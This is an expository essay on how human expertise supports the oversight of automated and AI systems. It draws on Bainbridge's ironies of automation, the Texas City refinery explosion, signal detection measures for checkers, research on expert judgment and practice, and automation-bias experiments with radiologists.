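# Human judgment as an accumulated skill: how years of practice support the oversight of automated systems

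## What must a person overseeing an automated system be able to do?

Automated systems steer aircraft, regulate chemical plants, mark suspicious regions on medical scans and write software. In most of these settings a person, the overseer, remains responsible for checking the system's work, and for correcting it or taking over when it fails. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider human oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise asks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Laws such as the EU's AI Act now require a human overseer, but that person's presence alone does not meet this standard.

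Overseers have usually become competent through years of doing the work themselves. Automation removes much of that work, and may remove the competence too. Psychologists who studied industrial control rooms raised this worry in the early 1980s, and researchers in medicine and software now raise it about artificial intelligence (AI).

### Four tasks in one control room

A person overseeing an automated system must be able to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide whether to intervene, and take over. Gaube and colleagues use nearly the same division. In their example, a radiologist spots a false finding by an AI tool, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a similar list in its *General Methodology of an Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2021): detection, understanding, decisionmaking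 and action execution, plus coordination between teams.

An accident shows what each task demands. On 23 March 2005 a crew at BP's refinery in Texas City was restarting a distillation tower, a tall column that separates hydrocarbons by boiling point, and overfilled it. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded. It killed 15 people and injured 180, by the count in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a digest that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued in 2025. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the liquid level that the crew's instrument displayed with the level actually in the tower:

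| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The board operator, who ran the unit from a central control room, had no working gauge that showed the true level, but he could have used arithmetic to tell that the displayed level was wrong. Feed had been entering the tower for about three hours and none was leaving, so the level could not be falling, yet the display showed it falling steadily. An operator who keeps a running tally of what goes in and what comes out (a material balance) would have distrusted the instrument. Noticing a faulty reading therefore takes more than attention. The NRC describes detection as starting from a mental model of what to look for and where, and this holds even for alarms.

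To diagnose a problem, a person overseeing an automated system must know which faults would produce the pattern they see and which would not. At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose to 33 pounds per square inch, and the operators opened a valve to bring it down. During this and the other pressure spikes, they tried to lower the pressure without asking what caused it. Their training partly explains this. According to the CSB, it covered such things as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but not how to calculate material balances or what happens when a tower overfills.

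Deciding whether to intervene requires a sense of the risks of both acting and not acting, since stopping a process that is running normally costs money and can create hazards. The crew at Texas City did not connect adding feed with the risk of fire, so they could not weigh that risk against the drawbacks of stopping. An overseer also needs the authority and willingness to intervene, which Gaube and colleagues list alongside skill.

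Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill, knowledge of the plant's current state, and enough time to act. In one accident, the day lead operator shut off the fuel gas to a tower's furnace at 1:19:59 p.m., five seconds before a vapour cloud ignited.

Texas City illustrates the four tasks well but is weak evidence about automation, because a crew can fail at all four without automation having eroded its skills. A startup involves more manual work than normal operation. The board operator had worked twelve-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, BP had put off repairing the level instrument, and the one supervisor who knew the unit had left for a family emergency.

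The same operator had six years of experience at the control board, including four startups in the previous five years. Those years alone do not prove expertise, which means reliably performing better than less practised people on a defined kind of task. Judgment is the ability to assess a particular situation and decide what to do when written rules don't settle it. Much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical knowledge that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing the work or working beside someone who can.

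People disagree about how much room to give judgment. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that systems function only because people adapt where the plan does not fit, and that breaking procedure can be safer in unusual situations. At Texas City, however, following the written steps would have worked better. Managers left out a required safety review, and a supervisor stopped the alarm checks to save time.

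### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of how automation affects the person overseeing it. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove him. But the designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer has given little thought to supporting. The operator's main job is to watch the automatic controls and step in when they fail.

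A person overseeing an automated system must be able to take over, which requires skills that automation has stopped them from using. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a faulty plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has gone wrong.

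Knowledge declines in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and she argues that they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Nobody can write a procedure for every possibility, so firms train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to work out what to do when no procedure applies.

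A monitor who must act at once also lacks a picture of the plant's current state, however skilled he is. An operator in control carries this picture in his head, made up of predictions and decisions he has already worked out. Bainbridge calls it working storage. It takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process.

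In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, as when a backup high-level alarm did not sound at Texas City. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer works faster than the operator and on more variables, he cannot check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the firm installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear whether his judgment can be relied on.

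"Ironies of Automation" mentions in passing some concern that the automated plants of its day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If that is right, a good safety record in the first decades of automation is misleading, because it reflects skills built through manual work that newer operators no longer do. The most successful systems may then need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely require operators to intervene and so give them little practice.

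Part of this argument is close to logic. If designers automate what they can specify, people get the rest. Whether the rest is hard is already a factual matter, since firms also leave some tasks to people because automating them would not pay. Several other steps are claims that evidence could refute:

- skills fade through disuse, far enough and fast enough to matter (later researchers have measured this in pilots and doctors);
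- the necessary knowledge comes only through practice with feedback;
- people who merely watch a system miss failures that they would catch while controlling it;
- newcomers who learn on automated systems oversee them less well than the former manual operators did.

Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), cites an early experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling the system manually than while monitoring an automated one. The studies that Bainbridge cites are more mixed. In one, manual control gave better results on a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, presumably because the autopilot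 freed them to think. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring also looks too absolute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing newer vigilance research, describes monitoring that degrades gradually with time on task.

Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the problems she described remained unsolved after more than three decades. He counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by late 2016, but that measures only its influence. The accidents he draws on can show that a mechanism operates, but they cannot alone show how often it does harm, because investigators seldom study the occasions when an operator took over smoothly.

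*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little supervision. The argument fits agents well in one respect, since they produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. But Bainbridge's monitor watches for rare departures from a known target, whereas a person checking long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with and may encounter errors frequently.

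### Three causes of failed oversight

An overseer may miss an error because they lack the skill to see it, deferred to the machine, or were not following the situation. The outcome looks the same in all three cases, and writers on automation often fail to distinguish between them.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it. Medical educators use both terms, and UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) adds "mis-skilling", which means learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools. It is unclear how common these problems are. The medical journal publisher JMIR cautions that few data exist and that reports often seem to contradict each other.

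A person overseeing an automated system can also fail by deferring to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines the second kind of error. It deals with AI models that leave out safety-critical findings when their instructions point them elsewhere, and predicts that a clinician relying on such a model would not recover the omitted finding unaided. Even a highly skilled person can fail in this way by not looking.

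The remaining cause is the lack of what Bainbridge called working storage. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a loss of situation awareness, in which people who go from actively participating to passively receiving information stop perceiving and understanding what is going on around them. An operator can also lack working storage when no AI is involved. At Texas City, the night lead operator who first filled the tower left the refinery at 5:00 a.m., and the day board operator did not arrive until 6:06.

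A few tests would separate the causes. The first is to measure how well the person does the task with the aid switched off. Poor performance means the skill is missing. If the person does well alone but accepts wrong advice once the aid is back on, the problem is deference. If they handle a case well from the beginning but stumble when handed one midway, and recover after a few minutes of catching up, the problem is situation awareness. Identifying the cause matters because more practice at the task may do little for someone who has the skill but does not use it.

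### Measuring whether a checker notices

Of the four tasks, noticing is the easiest to put a number on. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach it through signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. Give a checker a batch of work containing known errors. The detection rate is the share of real errors the checker catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items the checker wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since anyone can catch every error by flagging everything. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

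$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent is in the middle, so its z is 0. For 80 percent z is about 0.84, and for 5 percent it is about −1.64. A checker who catches 80 percent of errors with a false alarm rate of 5 percent therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or roughly 2.5.

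In signal detection theory, d′ is the distance between the average signal and the average noise. When d′ is zero, the checker cannot tell signal from noise (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The calculation assumes that the evidence for both follows bell curves of equal width, which may not hold in real work.

A second checker might catch 95 percent of errors but wrongly flag 20 percent of correct items. The sum is 1.64 + 0.84, again about 2.5. The two checkers are equally good at telling errors from correct work and differ only in how much evidence they need before objecting. In a batch of 1,000 items with 20 errors, the first catches 16 errors and raises 49 false alarms, while the second catches 19 and raises 196. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal shifts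 in this threshold for objecting.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for objecting as the odds that an item is correct, multiplied by the relative stakes of false alarms and misses. With 20 errors in 1,000 items, the odds are 49 to 1. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the checker should object only when the evidence is at least 49 times more likely to come from an error than from correct work. An overseer of a very reliable system may therefore miss more errors because the best threshold is high, even with d′ unchanged, so a falling detection rate does not by itself show that skill has declined.

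If a checker catches all five planted errors in a small test, the detection rate is 100 percent and z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch and one error, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent. Also, d′ measures only whether people notice a problem. The operators at Texas City noticed the pressure spikes, but they opened a valve and left the feed running.

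## How does practice build judgment, and when does it fail to?

The falling gauge at Texas City looked wrong only to someone who expected the level to rise. In psychologists' rough account of such expectations, people who see many cases of one kind come to remember the patterns that recur, learn what usually follows each one, and notice when something else does. Most of the evidence on remembering patterns comes from chess, and much of the evidence on expectation and surprise comes from firefighters.

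### Memory for patterns

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think about a move. The masters hit on good moves early, without searching through more possibilities than the weaker players, who spent their time working out the consequences of bad moves. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for about five seconds.

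Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game, then set up what they remembered on an empty board. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. Chase and Simon also tested the players on boards with the pieces arranged at random. On these boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

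Chase and Simon proposed that the master saw groups of related pieces, which they called chunks, where the beginner saw single pieces, so his advantage was not simply a better memory. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, five items cover most of the board. They estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Remembering a whole game seems to matter much less. In another test, the master recognised four of nine positions from published games, yet he recalled those four hardly better than the rest (83 against 79 percent of the pieces).

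The 1973 experiment had only three players, and later work changed one part of its result. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) gathered 13 experiments that had used random boards. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all of them except the 1973 experiment. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 chess rating points, compared with about five on real positions. Gobet and Simon argue that a player who knows more patterns will find more of them on a random board by luck, which fits the theory of chunks rather well.

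Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat skilled players' good recall of a board as a by-product of a more useful ability to understand how a position came about and where it is likely to lead. They describe the same kind of understanding in expert firefighters, who think about what produced a fire and what it will do next, while novices attend to features such as its colour and heat.

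Experienced people also know where to look. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, presumably because the list drew their attention to features they would rightly have ignored.

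### Recognising a fire

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers for the US Army, which wanted to know how people decide under extreme time pressure. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. Each described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it and, at each point where more than one action was possible, asked what the officer had noticed, what he had considered and why he acted as he did. They found 156 such points in 32 incidents.

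At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do, usually in less than a minute. Many did not feel they had decided anything. They compared options side by side at fewer than 12 percent of the points, although textbook theories of decision making have people list their options, score each one and pick the best. They drew on a particular earlier incident only three times. In one case, a billboard above a burning building reminded a commander of another that had fallen, so he moved the crowd back. The officers had seen hundreds of house fires, which had merged in memory into a general idea of how a house fire goes.

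The researchers called their account the recognition-primed decision model. In a later talk, Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, laid it out as three levels of difficulty:

- In the simplest case the commander recognises the situation, and with it knows which cues matter, what to expect next, what he can hope to achieve and what people normally do.
- If events contradict his expectations, he looks for another explanation that fits what he now sees.
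- If he doubts that the usual action will work here, he plays it through in his head. He adjusts it if he foresees a problem, and drops it for the next option if he cannot fix it.

An experienced commander takes the first action he expects to work rather than looking for the best one. One rescue shows how fast this is and how it can go wrong. A semi-conscious woman hung face down from the supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he pictured the danger of turning her over. A second kind of strap had the same drawback. He then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind, and ordered it brought up. All this took less than a minute. But ladder belts are sized for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped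 through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been better.

The important part of the model for oversight is what happens when an expectation fails. In another incident, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on the apparent source of a house fire, but it had less effect than expected. The lieutenant also noticed that the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement below them. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought the mismatch between these cues had alarmed him, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

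Such expectations can be quite exact. When water reaches the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. During a fire at a plastics factory, it did not, and the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Someone who did not know how long the smoke takes to change would have seen nothing odd.

### What the interviews can show

Interviews are good at bringing out such cues, which few manuals mention, but they are much weaker evidence that recognition leads to good decisions. Klein and colleagues did not score the decisions for correctness, and they found errors of judgment in some of the incidents. Every officer had at least 12 years of experience, so the study had no novices for comparison. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing, so the researchers often had to supply the alternatives. Nobody formally tested whether two people would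 code the same interview alike. The officers may also have misremembered details, although most of the incidents were less than a year old.

The main finding is more believable because the interviewers first pressed each officer for signs of deliberate comparison, and accepted another description only when they found none. Any bias from leading questions should therefore have worked against the result. Klein later reviewed 25 decisions labelled as poor and found that lack of experience was by far the most common reason. This supports the model, but he assigned the reasons after the event.

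Better evidence comes from nurses in intensive care for newborns, whose accounts researchers could compare with medical facts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they could not explain how they knew. When interviewers took them through specific cases, the nurses described a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. With enough effort, people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into writing.

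### Two conditions for learning from experience

Daniel Kahneman, known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, known for showing how well it can work, set out to write about their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Regular cues don't have to be certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards follow stable odds, so skilled players do better over time.

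The nurse who cares for newborns meets both conditions. An infection produces early signs, she sees many sick babies, and a blood test soon shows whether she was right. A political expert who forecasts events years ahead meets neither. Large historical developments depend on accidents that nobody can foresee, and the outcome arrives long after the forecast and may not show whether it was right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such forecasts for about fifteen years and found that highly experienced experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. More practice at a task like that would presumably not improve an expert's judgment.

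Experience sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

This reasoning can become circular, because when experts do badly, one can always say afterwards that their environment was irregular. Kahneman and Klein concede that Tetlock's result was not obvious in advance. Researchers can avoid the circularity by looking for the cues independently of the experts' performance, for instance by testing whether a statistical formula can use them to predict the outcome. Even good conditions don't guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet they paid too much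 attention to how a player looked and too little to things that mattered more.

We cannot tell from someone's confidence whether they have met these conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure after each interview how that person would turn out. The training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but his feeling of certainty did not go away. People tend to feel sure when the facts in front of them fit together, and several pieces of weak evidence fit together very well when they repeat one another. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90 percent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

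Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, are better at recognizing the limits of their competence and often decline to judge matters outside it. Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. If they are right, people learn those limits from the same feedback that builds their skill.

### Is oversight a good place to learn?

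Checkers often don't find out about the errors they miss. The checker in the earlier example catches 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 items and raises 49 false alarms. Somebody looks into the 65 items she flagged, so she learns which of those objections were sound. She approved the other 935, including four that are wrong, and she never hears about those four unless a patient comes back or a program crashes. If she grew careless and caught only eight errors, she would receive less bad news than before.

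The problem is worse when failures are rare. If a system goes wrong once in 10,000 items and a person checks 100 items a day, an error reaches her about twice a year. The nurse learned her cues by seeing sick babies regularly. An overseer who gets two cases a year, and misses some of them, could work for a decade without seeing enough failures to learn what they have in common.

The machine's errors may also lack regular cues. A wrong paragraph can read as fluently as a right one, and the kinds of error may change when the supplier updates the system. An overseer's knowledge of the underlying work does not depend on such cues. A radiologist who has read scans for years and followed up the patients knows what a tumour looks like, whether a person or a machine wrote the draft report.

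Overseers therefore bring most of their judgment from elsewhere, usually from having done the job in a setting where they saw the consequences of their bad decisions. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can test how far this judgment helps them catch a machine's mistakes. Whether newcomers can acquire it while working with an AI system is a separate question. Kahneman and Klein held that people must continue to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, but that this is difficult because the supervisors become passive.

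### How much does practice explain?

The best-known theory of how people become experts comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who thought the kind of practice mattered more than time on the job. In 1993 he and two colleagues studied 30 violin students in West Berlin in three groups of ten: those whose teachers thought them capable of an international solo career, good students from the same department, and students from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. The better groups had practised more, and the most accomplished musicians averaged around 10,000 hours by early adulthood. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among very good players.

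Ericsson called the effective kind of practice "deliberate practice." In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) define it as practice in which a qualified teacher sets a goal for the individual student, who must be able to picture the result. The teacher also supplies an exercise that gives immediate feedback, and the student repeats it, correcting each attempt. In *Outliers*, Malcolm Gladwell turned Ericsson's research into a "10,000-hour rule" for practice in general, which Ericsson rejected. He said there was nothing magical about the number and that winning an international piano competition probably takes nearer 25,000 hours.

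Other psychologists found a smaller role for practice. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 157 results from more than 11,000 people. It appeared as *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), and the three later corrected the figures, which they give in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*:

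| Field | Share of the differences in performance that practice explains |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All fields together | 14% |

These shares are squared correlations, or proportions of variance. The overall correlation between practice and performance was 0.38, which squared is about 0.14. The figures describe differences between people and do not measure how much any one person gains from practice. If four people all improve with every hour but start at different levels and learn at different speeds, the one with the most hours may be the worst. In one chess club, members' estimates of how much practice they had needed to reach master level ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

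*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the Berlin violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study. Hours of practice no longer rose with each level of skill. Practice still had a substantial effect, but it was considerably smaller than in Berlin.

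Ericsson and Harwell replied that the meta-analysis had mostly measured something else. It counted lectures, team training and, for one group of athletes, hours spent watching their sport on television. When they kept only the studies that met their own criteria for practice and performance, the correlation rose to 0.54, which explains 29 percent of the differences. They then allowed for the fact that people remember their practice hours badly, using the standard correction:

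$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_{\text{practice}} \times R_{\text{performance}}}}$$

Each R is a reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how closely repeated measurements agree. If reliability is 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, the correlation becomes 0.54 / √0.48, or about 0.78, and practice explains 61 percent of the differences in performance.

The result depends heavily on those two numbers. Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8, and Hambrick and colleagues point out that using 0.8 for both measures lowers the share to 46 percent. They also complain that he excluded several studies he had once cited in support of his theory. Ericsson maintained in a further reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), that the 1993 paper already contained all his criteria. Even in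 his narrower selection of studies, practice with a teacher predicted performance no better than well-directed practice alone (0.56 against 0.51, a difference that could easily be chance).

The argument is unsettled for music and chess, but it matters less for choosing overseers than it might seem, because neither side believes that simply doing a job makes someone an expert. Ericsson and Harwell call ordinary work experience "naïve practice", the least useful kind. The 1 percent figure for professions probably underestimates what good training does, since so few jobs include anything like a violin lesson, but it is still a reason not to rank professionals by the hours they have put in.

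### Long service and simple formulas

People commonly improve until they are good enough for their work and then level off. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older group, aged 52 to 68, had practised alone for almost 58,000 hours on average and the young group for about 18,000. The older pianists played no better. Much of their practice since graduating had gone into maintaining skills they already had, though age may also have held some of them back.

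The most troubling evidence comes from studies of doctors. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covered 62 studies, reported in 59 papers, that related a physician's age or years in practice to medical knowledge or quality of care. More than half suggested that performance declined with age or experience. In 15 of the studies, doctors with more years in practice were less likely to follow standards for screening and diagnostic tests. Choudhry called the results paradoxical in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2005), because most people assume that experience improves care.

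The review refutes the idea that years in practice guarantee good care, and lack of feedback is a plausible reason they don't. A doctor who prescribes last decade's treatment sees most patients recover and thank her, but never sees how they would have done on the new one. Robert Fletcher, one of the three reviewers and a retired internist, said that older physicians easily feel they are doing the right thing because their patients like and trust them. But the review does not show that doctors' judgment decays. A doctor who graduated thirty years ago also learned different medicine, so the comparison mixes the effect of long practice with the effect of old training. Following current guidelines is also not the same as judgment. According to American Medical News (2005), the review allowed that judgment and other unmeasured skills might improve with age.

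Simple formulas have often matched or beaten experienced professionals at prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of basic statistical formulas, on matters such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A meta-analysis in 2000 covered 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in eight, and there was no real difference in 65.

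A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg suggests why. He asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. The formula was almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinician it copied. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency. People often judge the same case differently when they see it twice.

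Kahneman and Klein do not conclude from this that experts are incompetent. In these studies the cues were weak and the outcomes hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong as well. Nobody has found clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that a formula used. Formulas also have demanding requirements: the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and stable conditions. Where these are met, as in approving personal loans, Kahneman and Klein think lenders were right to replace human judgment.

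An overseer who overrules a well-tested formula after looking at the same weak cues it uses will probably make the results worse, but one who knows a fact the formula leaves out, or sees that conditions have changed, can improve on it. Experience is useful mainly in the second case, and an overseer who feels equally sure in both may not know which one they are in.

### Why expertise stays narrow

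If expertise consists largely of remembered patterns, it should help little where the patterns are different, and research supports this. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in which top chess masters beat ordinary people on memory tests that involved chess, but not on other memory tests.

Experienced people can have good judgment in some parts of a job and poor judgment in others. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, among them test pilots, grain inspectors and livestock judges, and others in which they perform badly, such as stockbrokers and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is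 the norm among professionals.

One incident in the fire study was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for nearly a week, on a scale the local commanders had never faced. They had to compare options or invent new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. Their years of fighting house fires did not tell them what to do, but they realised that their experience was not enough and eventually called in consultants.

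Experts who do not realise where their skill ends are more dangerous than those who do. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may feel just as sure about whether its shares are cheap, where he has no skill. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, predicts that experts will do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own but have different causes, because novices are at least cautious. So far this is a theory without new data. Knowledge of causes may transfer to unfamiliar problems somewhat better than memory for patterns does. Larrick and Feiler mention that kidney specialists draw on basic science more than students do when a patient's symptoms are complicated.

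Checking a machine's output is similar to doing the work oneself, but it is a separate task with its own cues. A programmer who writes excellent code may not be good at finding faults in code written by someone else or by an AI system, so that skill has to be tested directly.

### Choosing an overseer

A firm that needs an overseer should therefore measure how well candidates perform the actual task. It can give them a batch of real past cases with known answers, some containing errors, and compute each person's detection rate, false-alarm rate and d′. The batch has to be fairly large. With only 20 errors, a person who catches 80 percent in the long run could easily score anywhere between about 60 and 100 percent, and the firm would be choosing largely by luck. With 100 errors, the range narrows to roughly 72 to 88 percent.

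Two additions take little extra effort. Repeating some cases without warning shows whether the candidate judges them the same way twice, something Goldberg's clinicians did not do reliably. Asking how sure the candidate is of each answer shows whether they are right more often when they are more confident.

Such a test cannot cover emergencies that nobody has seen, so a firm may have to rely on what colleagues say about how a person handled earlier ones. Researchers who study fire commanders choose their experts in a similar way, and they look for evidence that fires under those commanders caused less damage. The interviewer can also ask candidates how they found out about their mistakes in past jobs. Someone with five years in a job where they found out about every mistake within days has probably learned more than someone with twenty-five years in a job where they never did.

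## Do experienced people catch more of a machine's mistakes?

Several research groups have given people a machine's work containing known errors and counted how many errors they caught. More skilled people usually caught more, but in most of the experiments even the best group missed many. In one experiment, trained professionals scored lower than members of the public because they rejected too much correct advice.

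### Radiologists and wrong advice

The best-known experiment used mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists grade them on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from normal to probably cancer and guides the patient's further care. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The researchers had supplied the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 gave the wrong grade.

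| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong grade, a very experienced radiologist graded five or six correctly, and an inexperienced one two or three. The very experienced group had more than 15 years in the job on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report by the Radiological Society of North America. Thomas Dratsch told the society he had expected wrong advice to affect less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that it also misled very experienced ones.

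All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but the experienced radiologists disagreed more often when it was wrong. Their advantage can't have come from a general habit of disagreeing, because that would have led them to reject some correct suggestions too.

The experiment does not show why the others went along with wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well the radiologists would have graded the same images without one. The inexperienced ones may have lacked the skill to see the error, or they may have had the skill but deferred to the suggestion. The fall from 80 to 20 percent also overstates the harm compared with having no advice, since correct suggestions had helped to produce the 80 percent.

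The very experienced group had only five radiologists, but their scores were fairly close together, so the average for similar radiologists probably lies between 34 and 57 percent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make and that no patient depended on the answers. He concludes that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but that the experiment can't show how often this happens in routine screening.

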